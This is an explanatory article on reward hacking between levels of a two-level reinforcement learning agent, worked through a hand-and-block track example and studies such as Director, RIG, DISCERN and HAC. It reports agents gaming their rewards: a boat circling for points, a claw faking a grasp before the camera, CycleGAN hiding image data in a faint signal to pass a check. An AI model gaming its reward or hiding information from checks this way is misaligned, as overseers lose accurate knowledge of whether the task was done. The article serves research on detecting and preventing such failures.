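# Reward hacking between levels of a learned control hierarchy

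## How a two-level agent rewards itself

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent divides its decisions between levels. With two levels, the upper level sets a goal every few steps, and the lower level acts in the environment and receives reward for reaching that goal. Part of the reward therefore comes from inside the agent. Reward hacking between levels occurs when one level scores well on an internal measure but the agent doesn't do the job the designer wants.

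Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The robot's training uses only these rewards, which may not match what its owner means by a clean house.

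A much simpler case has a hand and a block on a track with positions from 0 to 10. The hand starts at 0 and the block at 2, and the task is to bring the block to 8. In each step the hand moves by one position or stays put. When it is at the block, it can carry the block along or move on without it. The state is the pair (hand, block), initially (0, 2). The environment gives the task reward, which represents the job the designer wants done. This reward is 1 on the step in which the block arrives at 8 and 0 on all other steps. The shortest solution takes eight steps, two to reach the block and six to carry it, and with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁷, about 0.48.

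### Why researchers split control into levels

An agent that moves at random on this track will eventually bring the block to 8. On longer tasks, random movement is not enough. Dharna and colleagues report that in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the final achievement is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent no usable signal to learn from. When a reward does arrive after thousands of actions, the learning algorithm still has to determine which of them contributed to it. This is called the credit assignment problem.

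Dividing control into levels helps with both exploration and credit assignment. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), explains that subgoals can be easier to attain than the whole task, and that an agent explores further if it commits to a stretch of coherent behaviour than if it decides afresh at every step. The agent then assigns credit to a handful of high-level decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. It can also reuse skills, such as opening doors, in another building. But the survey adds that a division that fits the task badly slows learning or rules out the best solution, and that finding a good division can take more experience than solving the problem without one.

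Most two-level agents still follow a scheme from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which described a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager and rewards or punishes it, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Commands need no predefined meaning. Each sub-manager learns to maximise its reward under the current command, and the command gets its meaning from the behaviour it comes to produce.

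Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, a sub-manager receives its reward for achieving its subgoal even if the manager's own goal fails, and receives nothing for missing it even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal. Only the top of the hierarchy learns from the external reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*). Early in training a manager's commands are mostly mistaken, so a worker that lost its reward for every mistake above it would learn very little. Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent before the agent has solved the task even once. A companion rule, information hiding, keeps each level's problem small. A manager sees the state only as coarsely as its own choices require, and a sub-manager does not know what task its manager has received.

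Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze. They divided the grid into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters again, and gave every region a manager. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search within the current one. They compared this agent with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. In a 32-by-32 maze, the agent learned more slowly at first because many of its low-level moves did not carry out the managers' commands, but later it learned much faster. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They had done little tuning, however, and advised caution about the comparison.

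In the maze experiment, a manager updated its estimates only after moves in which every level below had obeyed, so it learned only from what Dayan and Hinton called the "honest labour" of its sub-managers. Dayan and Hinton could enforce this because obedience was easy to check. After an order to go south, the agent either had or had not entered the region to the south, and the designers had drawn the regions themselves. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) note in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that in this method the set of commands and the reward function for each are in place before learning begins.

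Later work loosened that arrangement. Klissarov and colleagues trace the line from FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system, to successors such as HIRO and Director. FeUdal Networks has neural networks at both levels. Each goal is a direction in a learned space, and the worker earns reward for moving that way. Goals in these systems are vectors of numbers, and a measure of distance or direction determines how well the worker follows them.

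### One cycle of the loop

The upper-level policy is now called the manager and the lower-level policy the worker. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe the loop the two policies share in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, and later papers repeat this description with small changes.

A cycle begins every k steps, when the manager observes the state and picks a subgoal g, a point in the goal space. The designer fixes k beforehand, and in the track example k is 4. The goal encoder φ is a function that maps each state to a point in the goal space, and g stands for any state s with φ(s) = g. In the simplest case, φ copies the state, so g = (4, 4) means that the hand and the block are both at position 4.

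For the next k steps the worker observes the state and the subgoal, takes an action, and receives the internal reward

r = −D(φ(s), g),

where s is the state after the action and D is a distance. The highest possible reward is 0, and the worker gets it by being at the subgoal. Let D be the gap between the hand's position and its target plus the gap between the block's position and its target. At the start the distance to (4, 4) is 4 + 2 = 6. A worker that walks to the block and takes it along passes through (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and receives −5, −4, −2 and 0.

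After the four steps, the manager receives the summed task reward, here 0, and picks its next subgoal. If it picks (8, 8), the worker carries the block through (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7) and arrives on the eighth step, and the manager receives 1. The manager has then solved the task in two decisions, while the worker has made eight, received a graded reward after each, and never had direct access to the task reward.

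The distance can be Euclidean, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, or a yes-or-no test of arrival. A subgoal can also be a displacement. Zhang and colleagues then add the old state to it and subtract the new one after every step, so that it keeps pointing at the same place. For example, "four to the right" becomes "three to the right" once the hand has moved right by one. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same pair of rewards. One of its tasks is similar to the hand and block: a robot arm has to bring a puck-shaped object to a target. The task reward is 0 when the distance to the target is below a threshold and −1 otherwise. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the scheme, with a subgoal every K steps, a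 worker with a distance-based reward and a manager that maximises the return from the environment.

Under reward hiding, a manager's mistake can train the worker to avoid completing the task. Suppose the agent has reached (4, 4) and the manager mistakenly sets (4, 4) again. A worker that stays put receives 0 on each of the four steps, while a worker that completes the task by carrying the block on to 8 receives −2, −4, −6 and −8.

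The designer writes the task reward and the rule for the internal reward, including k and D, but the rule does not specify a particular goal. On the track it covers 121 possible subgoals (eleven hand positions times eleven block positions), each of which gives the worker a different reward function. The manager chooses which of these functions is in force at a given moment. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this division explicit. With three objects in a room, the manager may have three messages to choose from, and each message sets the worker's reward to the negative distance from a different object.

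Zhang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both assume that the designer supplies φ, the mapping from states to goals. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), a neural network learns this mapping, and the worker's reward is a distance in the network's output space. The designer of such an agent writes neither the goals nor the code that defines what they mean.

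### Where reward hacking can enter

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is scoring well on the reward measured in training while doing badly at what that reward stands for. In a well-known case, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to Dharna and colleagues, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which depends on whether raising the expected return on the measured reward can ever lower the expected true return.

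A reward that the agent computes for itself can fail in the same way. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new screens. Raising the threshold for novelty fixed the problem.

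In the boat race, the recorded reward was high, and only a person watching could see that something was wrong. A two-level agent records both an internal reward and a task reward, so anyone who compares them can see a fault when the internal reward is high and the task reward is low. The comparison doesn't show where the fault lies. In such a case, the subgoal's intended effect is missing, meaning the change in the world that makes the subgoal useful for the task. For (4, 4), this effect is the block's movement towards 8. The effect can be lost in three parts of the agent.

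| Part of the agent | What its training improves | How it can score without the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Closeness to the subgoal at each step | It comes close enough by the measure while the block stays where it was |
| Goal encoder | A training objective of its own, such as estimating how many steps apart two states are | It blurs or drops a feature of the state that the task depends on |
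| Manager | Task reward over k steps, in some systems with a bonus for nearby subgoals | It sets subgoals that the present state already meets, or nearly meets |

The worker can get close to its subgoal without moving the block. If the subgoal is (4, 4) and the hand moves to position 4 without the block, it ends in (4, 2), and the distance falls from 6 to 2. A worker that maximised its reward exactly would still carry the block, because its four rewards would then total −11 instead of −14. But moving the hand alone is easier to learn than carrying the block, and if the designer counts any distance up to 2 as success, the agent's log will record the subgoal as reached. A robot claw did something similar in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe. People watched the claw through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to place itself between the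 camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. It stopped doing this after the researchers added visual cues for depth.

Even a worker that maximises its reward exactly goes wrong if its encoder is bad. If φ keeps the hand's position and drops the block's, (4, 2) and (4, 4) become the same point in the goal space. The worker then receives −3, −2, −1 and 0 whether or not it brings the block, so its reward does not favour bringing it. In the extreme case, encoder collapse, φ sends all states to nearly the same point and every subgoal looks reached from the start. An encoder receives no reward, but its training objective can be misleading in the same way. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), an encoder learned from value estimates captured the distance in time between states well in every environment tested, yet a worker using it reached its subgoals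 much less often than a worker with an encoder built around actions. Learned codes can also pass a check in an unintended way. According to Dharna and colleagues, CycleGAN, an image-translation system that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, stored the details of each photograph in the map as a high-frequency signal too faint for human readers to see. It passed the reconstruction check by using this signal to recover the photograph.

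The manager's part is harder to judge. At the start it can set (0, 2), the state the agent is already in, as the subgoal. The worker meets this trivial goal by doing nothing and collects the maximum reward of 0 on every step. A manager that learns from task reward alone gains nothing by this, but until the block first reaches 8 it also loses nothing, because every subgoal has brought in the same 0. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* adds a bonus to the manager's reward, based on the distance between the present state and the subgoal, to discourage subgoals that are too hard to reach. On the track, such a bonus would make (0, 2) the best choice until the first success, and every trivial goal would make that success less likely.

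A neighbouring field offers evidence that training can push a task-setter in this direction. In PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, one network designs tasks for two others, and its score is the difference between their results. When the researchers applied the method to robot control, the designing network appeared to tell the two apart, making the task easier for the one whose success raised its score and using stronger forces against the other. The researchers did not fully establish how it told them apart. Like a manager, the designing network scored higher when a partner whose task it set succeeded, though it is not a manager in the sense used here.

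Making subgoals harder does not reliably solve the problem. Luo and colleagues plotted the paths of earlier hierarchical agents in simulated mazes and found that an agent explored inefficiently, and could get stuck near its starting position, when the manager adapted to what the worker could already do. When the manager instead imposed subgoals regardless of the worker's ability, some were unattainable, and the worker failed repeatedly with little to learn from.

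## Choosing how the worker's success is measured

The encoder and the measure of closeness both affect how easily a worker can get close to its subgoal without producing the intended effect. The measure can be a distance, a distance with a cut-off, an angle, or a similarity that the agent learns.

On the track, suppose the goal encoder divides the block's position by ten, so that φ = (hand, 0.1 × block). A subgoal with hand and block both at 8 becomes (8, 0.8), and the initial state becomes (0, 0.2). The L2 (straight-line) distance between them is √(8² + 0.6²), about 8.02. If the worker moves only the hand to 8, the distance falls to 0.60, although the block is still six positions short of its target.

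With a success threshold of 1.0, every state with the hand at 8 counts as a success, including the one with the block at 2, because even a block at position 0 is only 0.8 from its target in this goal space.

If the worker receives the negative distance as its reward, carrying the block still gives a higher reward than moving the hand alone, but only slightly. Over eight steps, the total reward is −64.2 for a worker that does nothing, −29.0 for one that moves the hand alone, and −28.1 for one that brings the block along. Moving the hand alone therefore achieves 97 percent of the possible improvement, and a learning algorithm that works from noisy estimates can easily settle on that behavior. With the threshold as the reward, the difference disappears, because the worker first comes within 1.0 of the subgoal on the eighth step whether or not it brings the block.

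A stricter threshold has a different drawback. At 0.1 the block must be within one position of its target, but the hand must be within a tenth of a position. Someone has to choose the threshold by making a judgement about the task. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, describe this choice in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), a method in which each level sets goals for the one below. In the pendulum swing-up task, the pendulum succeeds when it is inside a box around the subgoal and moving below a certain speed. The designer picks the size of the box by hand. They add that the environment's definition of success is not always the best one for subgoals.

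### Direction and length

An alternative is to compare directions. The cosine similarity of a state vector s and a goal vector g is

cos(s, g) = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖),

where s · g is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖s‖ is the length of s. The result is 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Length has no influence on it, and on the track this makes matters worse. When the hand arrives at the block, the state's point is (2, 0.2), exactly a quarter of (8, 0.8). The cosine is then 1, so the worker has the full reward after two steps, before the block has moved at all.

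In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a more general problem with ignoring the length of the state vector. They argue that it encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where all coordinates are 0, because a small movement there can turn the vector towards any goal. If the goal is (0, 10) and the state is (0.01, 0.1), the worker is almost ten units short of the goal, yet the cosine is 0.995. If the manager next sets the goal (10, 0), the worker can score 0.995 again by moving about 0.13 units, to (0.1, 0.01). A worker that had actually gone to (0, 10) would be about 14 units from the new goal.

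Their agent, Director, uses a max-cosine reward instead, which divides by the larger of the two lengths both times:

r = (g · s) / m², with m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖).

For the goal (0, 10) and the state (0.01, 0.1), m is 10 and the reward is 0.01. Overshooting also lowers the reward, which is 1 only when the state equals the goal. At (0, 20), for example, the reward is 200/400, or 0.5.

For the subgoal with hand and block at 8, the measures give these values on the track:

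| State (hand, block) | L2 distance | Within 1.0? | Cosine | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the start | 8.02 | no | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| (2, 2), hand at the block | 6.03 | no | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| (8, 2), hand moved alone | 0.60 | yes | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| (8, 8), block delivered | 0 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Max-cosine removes the false full score at (2, 2). It barely changes the score for moving the hand alone, because that error comes from the encoder, which makes the block's share of the vector tiny.

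The drift towards the origin is a prediction from the formula, and Hafner and colleagues report no experiment in which a worker behaved this way. They say cosine similarity worked better than L2 distance in practice, but their published comparison omits plain cosine. It covers four rewards: max-cosine, negative L2 distance, the plain inner product g · s, and the inner product divided by the squared length of the goal. Across eight tasks, the three rewards built on inner products performed well and L2 did substantially worse.

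Both forms of the inner product succeeded as rewards, even though they give the worker more for overshooting its goal, a flaw much like the one predicted for plain cosine. For the goal (0, 10), the scaled form gives 1 at the goal and 2 at (0, 20). This did no obvious harm in the eight tasks. A formula can favour states that the worker can't reach or never encounters in training. The argument about the origin is therefore a reason to avoid plain cosine, but not evidence that agents using it fail.

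The paper's hypothesis is that L2 is weak because, unlike an inner product, it doesn't let a goal leave parts of the state open. When a coordinate of the goal is 0, the matching coordinate of the state has no effect on the inner product, but L2 requires it to be 0 too. For the goal (8, 0) and the state (8, 6), the scaled inner product is 1 and the L2 distance is 6. Max-cosine leaves the second coordinate only partly open, because the 6 lengthens the state vector, which lowers the reward to 0.64.

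### Director and its tests

Director learns from camera images. Its world model, a set of neural networks, compresses what the agent has observed so far into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model predicts the next vector from this vector and an action, and it can also reconstruct the image and predict the task reward. Both policies train on sequences that the world model predicts.

Choosing 1,024 numbers at a time would be a very hard control problem for the manager, so Director uses a goal autoencoder. One network compresses the vector into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and another expands the code back into 1,024 numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error and encourages the use of all codes. The manager picks one of the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) codes every eight steps. It maximises task reward, with a weight of 1.0, plus a novelty bonus, with a weight of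 0.1. The bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is high for states unlike those the agent has stored.

The worker receives the expanded goal, not the code. Its reward depends on how closely the world model's vector for the current state matches that goal, so in the track's terms the world model serves as φ. Hafner and colleagues chose this arrangement because it makes the worker's learning nearly independent of the autoencoder, which keeps changing during training. In the standard version, the worker receives only the max-cosine reward and no task reward.

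They tested this version on two sets of tasks with very rare rewards. In the first, a simulated four-legged robot uses a first-person camera and the sensors in its body to find a fixed place in a 3D maze. It receives a reward only while it touches the goal object, and an episode lasts 3,000 steps. There were four mazes, with five training runs in each. DreamerV2, a similar agent without a hierarchy, learned only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, which has an exploration bonus but no hierarchy, made some progress in that maze but didn't find the best solution, and its chaotic movements often flipped the robot over. Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes.

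In the second set, the agent moves a square onto coloured pads and scores 10 points for activating all of them in the right order, with no reward for a partial sequence. The versions have three to six pads. DreamerV2 sometimes found the order with three pads and failed with more. Plan2Explore still scored with four, struggled with five and failed with six. Director found the order in every version.

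These results support the max-cosine reward indirectly. The worker never received the task reward, so Director could solve a maze only if matching a goal vector usually took the robot where it needed to go. But the curves plot task return, so they can't be used to count the subgoals that the worker earned a high reward for without actually reaching.

In an experiment without the goal autoencoder, the manager chose all 1,024 numbers directly. It did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with rarer rewards. The novelty bonus was necessary in the large maze, but only for the manager. Giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. The agent did not need the bonus on standard benchmarks, which mostly require little planning ahead. So a good result in the maze depends on much more than the choice of similarity.

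The world model can turn vectors into images, so the researchers could also look at the goals. In Pong, the manager's goals showed a higher score on the display, which the worker achieved by outplaying its opponent. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory. In a 3D arena, the worker reached the balloons in its goal images whatever texture the walls had. So a worker that leaves part of its goal unmatched has not always failed. The worker can't change the wall textures, and they don't matter to the task. But it can lose just as little reward by ignoring something that does matter, such as the block on the track.

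### Goals given as images

Researchers can study the measure of success on its own by training a single worker with no manager. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to reproduce a goal image, using practice goals that the agent generated at random. They rejected the L2 distance between pixels because similar arrangements of objects can look very different in an image. Pixel distance can also be small when an object is in the wrong place. An arm covers many more pixels than a small puck, so an image with the arm in place and the puck out of place can be close to the goal image.

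The RIG method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from that vector. The reward is the negative L2 distance between the latent vectors of the current image and the goal. When the researchers changed only the reward in a simulated pushing task, latent distance led to faster learning than pixel distance. It also clearly outperformed a version that weighted the latent coordinates by the encoder's precision, perhaps because very small variances made some rewards enormous.

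On a real robot, Nair and colleagues had no access to the puck's position during training, so their learning curve for the pushing task shows only the latent reward. They measured by hand how far the puck ended up from its target in 15 test runs. The mean error was 4.5 cm (standard deviation 2.5) with RIG and 14.9 cm (standard deviation 5.4) with a baseline that used pixel distance. Only the hand measurements show whether the latent reward matched the intended effect, because the curve could also have risen if the arm had moved to its place in the image and left the puck behind.

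Even a distance between true positions can be a poor reward. In a simulated task with two pucks, RIG did better than an agent that received the objects' exact coordinates. This is probably because the coordinate-based reward has local optima, states where every small change lowers the reward although a better state exists further away.

RIG's encoder learns to reconstruct images, and this training does not depend on what the worker can do. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, trained the measure of similarity together with the worker. Their agent, DISCERN, stores past observations and draws one of them as the goal. The worker then acts for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the "teacher", receives the final state and has to pick out the goal from a set that also contains K decoys. It assigns the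 goal g the probability

q(g | s) = exp(β e(s)·e(g)) / [exp(β e(s)·e(g)) + Σ exp(β e(s)·e(d))],

where s is the final state, e is a learned function that turns an image into a vector of length 1, the sum runs over the decoys d, and β is a constant set to K + 1. Training raises the probability of the correct goal. The worker's reward is e(s)·e(g), which for vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, or 0 if that is negative.

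Under this scheme, a feature that the worker cannot influence helps little in guessing the goal, so training tends to give it little weight. In the Atari game Seaquest, DISCERN matched the submarine's position in the goal image and ignored the fish. It reached a large fraction of its goals there and in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. Workers trained on pixel distance, on distance in an autoencoder or on the output of an adversarial network did not learn to reach goals reliably in either game.

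The same process can remove a feature that matters. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. Gravity makes most such goals unstable, and none of the other methods reliably matched even the cart's position. In DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, DISCERN roughly matched the wall and the horizon in the goal image but not the agent's position and viewpoint. Warde-Farley and colleagues found the failure with the pole because they checked each physical quantity separately, requiring it to match the goal to within 10 percent of its possible range. On the track, this rule would allow the hand and the block one position of error each, and moving the hand alone would fail. But applying the rule requires the true positions, which the worker in these experiments never received.

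A worker that cannot yet carry the block could get stuck in a similar way. Its final states would not indicate where the block is in the goal, so the learned similarity would come to depend on the hand, and carrying the block would not increase the reward. DISCERN partially guards against this by replacing the goal, in some training episodes, with a state from the end of the worker's own path and setting the reward to 1. This helps to distinguish block positions only if the block has moved at some point.

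Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, linked similarity to actions more directly. They trained a goal space on recorded interaction without rewards, so that the actions that led to a state are optimal when that state is the goal. They report that the resulting measures worked for reinforcement learning in three simulated environments and on two real manipulation problems.

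A low reward may also result from an unreachable goal. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG draws practice goals from its autoencoder and so assumes that every recorded state is reachable at any time. No behaviour can match a goal image that contains an object absent from the current scene.

### Altered goal spaces

One superfluous coordinate can fill a goal space with unreachable goals. Dwiel and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a random place or, in a second task, pick up an object and put it down at a random place. They started from a goal space known to work, the true x, y and z coordinates, and damaged it in controlled ways to imitate the flaws of a learned encoder. They compared HAC, which has a manager and a worker, with a single-level agent. Both learned with hindsight experience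 replay, which stores each experience several times, replacing the original goal with states the agent did reach. They ran 100 trials of the reaching task and 20 of the pick-and-place task for each combination of agent and goal space.

Rotating two axes by 45 degrees had no effect on either agent. A rotation mixes the coordinates but preserves every L2 distance, so this result shows that the networks could handle mixed coordinates but leaves a distorted measure untested. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of the success threshold, slowed the single-level agent but barely affected HAC. With much stronger noise, the single-level agent could no longer do the task.

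Adding one coordinate that was always 0, like an unused dimension in a variational autoencoder, kept HAC from converging within 100 epochs, although it had converged after 10 without the extra coordinate. The single-level agent learned as before.

Dwiel and colleagues concluded that the problem lay with the manager rather than the worker, because the manager failed to learn that only a small subset of its possible goals was valid. The experiment's settings make this plausible. The worker can never change the extra coordinate, but the manager can set the goal's value for it anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and success requires a total distance of at most 0.1. If the manager sets that value to 0.08, the worker has to be within 0.06 of the target in the real coordinates.

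They then removed the coordinate from the goals the manager received but kept it in the goals it set for the worker. HAC still failed in all 10 trials. Two remedies from the original HAC method did not help enough either: penalizing unreachable subgoals, and replacing the manager's goals in its stored experience with what the worker actually achieved.

This shows that a goal space can be harmful even when it contains everything the task needs, because the distance also counts meaningless coordinates. It is not a case of reward hacking by the worker. The experiments did not cover the error in the track example, where a coordinate that matters carries too little weight.

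### Remedies and their costs

The simplest fix on the track is to set goals only for the block. With φ equal to the block's position, the initial distance to the subgoal is 6, and moving only the hand doesn't reduce it. But the worker then gets no reward for approaching the block and has to find it by chance. Someone also has to know that the block is the relevant object, and a goal space that contains only the block is useless for a later task that depends on the hand.

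A more flexible version would let the manager decide which parts of the state count. For future work, Hafner and colleagues propose that the manager attach a mask to each goal, so that it specifies targets only for what is currently relevant. It could first set a position for the hand and then one for the block. HSD-3, an earlier hierarchical system, combined masks with goals for a robot's joints. Masks also create a new way for the manager to fail, because it can exclude parts of the state that matter. If it masks out the block, the worker can meet the goal completely by moving only the hand, and if it masks out everything, every goal is trivial.

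The designer can also give up reward hiding and reward the worker for the task as well. Hafner and colleagues compared two versions of Director on standard benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots. The worker learned only from its goals in one version, and from both goals and task reward, weighted 1.0 and 0.5, in the other. The goals-only version learned a wide range of tasks, and they found the task reward less important than expected. Adding it closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2 and produced a higher median score than DreamerV2's on 55 Atari games. They suggest that the manager's goals may be too coarse for some details, which a worker with access to the task reward can fill in by itself.

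If the worker also receives the task reward, a good score no longer shows whether the hierarchy works. In FeUdal Networks, both levels maximise the task reward, and the goals influence the worker only through an additional term. Hafner and colleagues note that this system showed no clear benefit over a recurrent network without a hierarchy, and they question what its upper level contributed. The worker can learn to ignore the manager, and it becomes less reusable because some of its skill is specific to one task. On the track, the worker's task reward also does nothing until the block has reached 8 for the first time.

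Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the distance to the goal from the worker's reward altogether. Their workers receive the advantage of the level above, a measure of how much better a goal turned out than the upper level would have expected on average. A common estimate of the advantage is

A = R + γV(s′) − V(s),

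where R is the task reward collected while the goal was in force, V is the manager's estimate of future task reward, and s and s′ are the states at the beginning and end of that period. Each of the k steps in the period earns A/k.

Suppose the manager's estimate on the track is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 at (4, 4), with no discounting. A worker that carries the block to 4 earns (0.8 − 0.5)/4, or 0.075, on each of four steps. A worker that moves the hand to 4 without the block ends in (4, 2). The hand is then two positions from the block, as it was at the start, so the estimate should again be 0.5 and the worker earns nothing. This calculation doesn't use the distance in the goal space.

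Marzi and colleagues credit the idea to Li and colleagues (2019), who worked on single agents, and extend it to teams with two or three levels, whose members exchange messages. With three levels, the middle one receives the top level's advantage plus the task reward of the worker it directs, while the workers receive only the middle level's advantage. They prove that a worker that maximises this reward also maximises the return on the task, assuming that the other levels do not change, the discount factors are close to 1, and goals do not last too long. In the experiments all levels learned at the same time, so the first assumption did not hold.

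In one experiment, ten agents gathered resources on a grid. An agent could consume a resource for immediate reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which prolonged the episode for everyone. In the hardest version, only the agents trained with the new method learned to cooperate, while those trained with three non-hierarchical methods maximised their individual reward. In another experiment, Marzi and colleagues varied the rewards for robots exploring an area together. Adding the task reward to the workers' advantage brought no improvement and made learning less efficient. This differs from the result with Director, probably because an advantage, unlike a max-cosine reward, already contains information about the task. Removing the task reward from the middle level led to poor results. None of these variants based the workers' reward on their distance to a goal, so the experiments don't measure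 how much reward hacking the new scheme prevents.

The scheme gives up two benefits of rewarding the worker for meeting its goals. Under reward hiding, the worker can start learning before the manager's estimates are informative, but here it can't, because the advantage is computed from those estimates. Every step under one goal also receives the same reward, so the worker has to learn which steps helped.

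The goal also no longer has a meaning that can be checked. It is now only an input to the worker's policy, and no reward depends on reaching it, so a log of subgoals reached would contain little useful information. Reward hacking is still possible because the estimate V is learned and can be wrong. If the manager overrates states in which the hand is at 8, the worker again earns reward by moving only the hand there, until enough task experience corrects the estimate.

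## Training the goal encoder while the agent uses it

So far, the encoder on the track, φ = (hand, 0.1 × block), has stayed fixed throughout training. A neural-network goal encoder usually learns alongside the manager and the worker, from the experience they collect. The worker's reward function then keeps changing, and the encoder can fail through collapse, aliasing or drift.

Collapse gives nearly all states the same code. Aliasing is the narrower problem of two states sharing a code when the agent needs to treat them differently. For example, (4, 2) and (4, 4) share a code when the encoder leaves out the block. Encoder drift means that the same state receives a different code later in training. Aliasing can occur without drift, since an encoder that has left out the block may never change again. An encoder that later halves both coordinates has drifted, but it doesn't alias states because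 each one still has its own code.

Aliasing can occur even when an encoder meets its training objective perfectly. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* illustrates this with an agent that steps left or right along the integers and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so an encoder that outputs the distance |s − g| allows exact value estimates. But a goal one step to the right and a goal one step to the left both get the code 1, so the worker can't tell which way to go. The signed difference s − g would keep the direction.

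The paper's condition for an adequate code is I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the code. The left side measures how much the goal reveals about the best action when the state and the code are already known. In this example, it is one bit if the two neighbouring goals are equally likely. Training the worker longer or on more data can't reduce it, because the missing information never reaches the worker.

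### When the encoder halves its scale

Suppose a training update halves the encoder's output on the track, so that φ = (0.5 × hand, 0.05 × block). The starting state now has the code (0, 0.1), and the state with hand and block at 8 has the code (4, 0.4). If the manager sets that state as the subgoal, the starting distance falls from 8.02 to 4.01 with no change in behaviour. A worker that brings the block there in eight steps now receives a total reward of −14.1 instead of −28.1. After three more halvings the starting distance is 0.50, and with a success threshold of 1.0 the agent logs the subgoal as reached before the worker moves.

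Many learning algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on each of them repeatedly. Each record holds the state, goal vector, action, reward and next state, and the goal vector keeps its old scale when the encoder shrinks. Under the new encoder, a stored goal of (8, 0.8) corresponds to hand and block both at 16, past the end of the track at 10. If the agent recomputes the reward, a worker that earned 0 for reaching 8 with both hand and block now gets −4.02. Even reaching 10 with both would give −3.01.

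If the agent keeps the old rewards instead, they contradict the new ones. The vector (4, 0.4) used to mean hand and block at 4, and it now means hand and block at 8. For a worker at (4, 4) with this goal, an old record has a reward of 0 and a new one has −2.01. A network fitted by least squares to equal numbers of both predicts about −1, which is wrong under either encoder.

The manager estimates how much task reward each goal vector will lead to. At (4, 4), it has learned that (8, 0.8) leads to a delivered block and that (4, 0.4) leads to nothing, because the hand and block are already there. These estimates are still correct just after the halving, since the worker's policy hasn't changed yet. But as the worker trains on the new rewards, it learns to respond to (4, 0.4) by bringing the block to 8. The manager then gives its lowest estimate to the goal that would get the block delivered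 and its highest to a goal that describes no state. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the manager estimates their value from the value of later ones.

The agent could avoid the impossible goals by storing the target state instead of its code and encoding (8, 8) again after each update. This works only if every goal comes from a known state, but a vector that the manager outputs directly may not be the code of any state.

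### Drift that earns reward and drift that follows the data

A halving can have two causes that look identical in the log. One is that the internal reward trains the encoder. If the encoder multiplies all coordinates by a scale c, the worker's reward is −c times the original distance. Lowering c raises the reward whenever the distance is above 0, so following the reward's gradient shrinks the encoder's output and eventually collapses it. If the manager outputs a bare vector rather than the code of a target state, the same gradient also pulls the code of the worker's current state towards that vector. Either way, the reward rises without the block moving, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

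The other cause is new data. An encoder with its own training objective changes its codes when the worker reaches unfamiliar states, which may raise or lower the internal reward. Nothing in this process favours a higher reward, so it is a source of error but not reward hacking. Sometimes the codes have to change. For example, if the encoder trained before the block had ever moved, nothing in its training required it to represent the block's position, and later goals can't include that position until it does.

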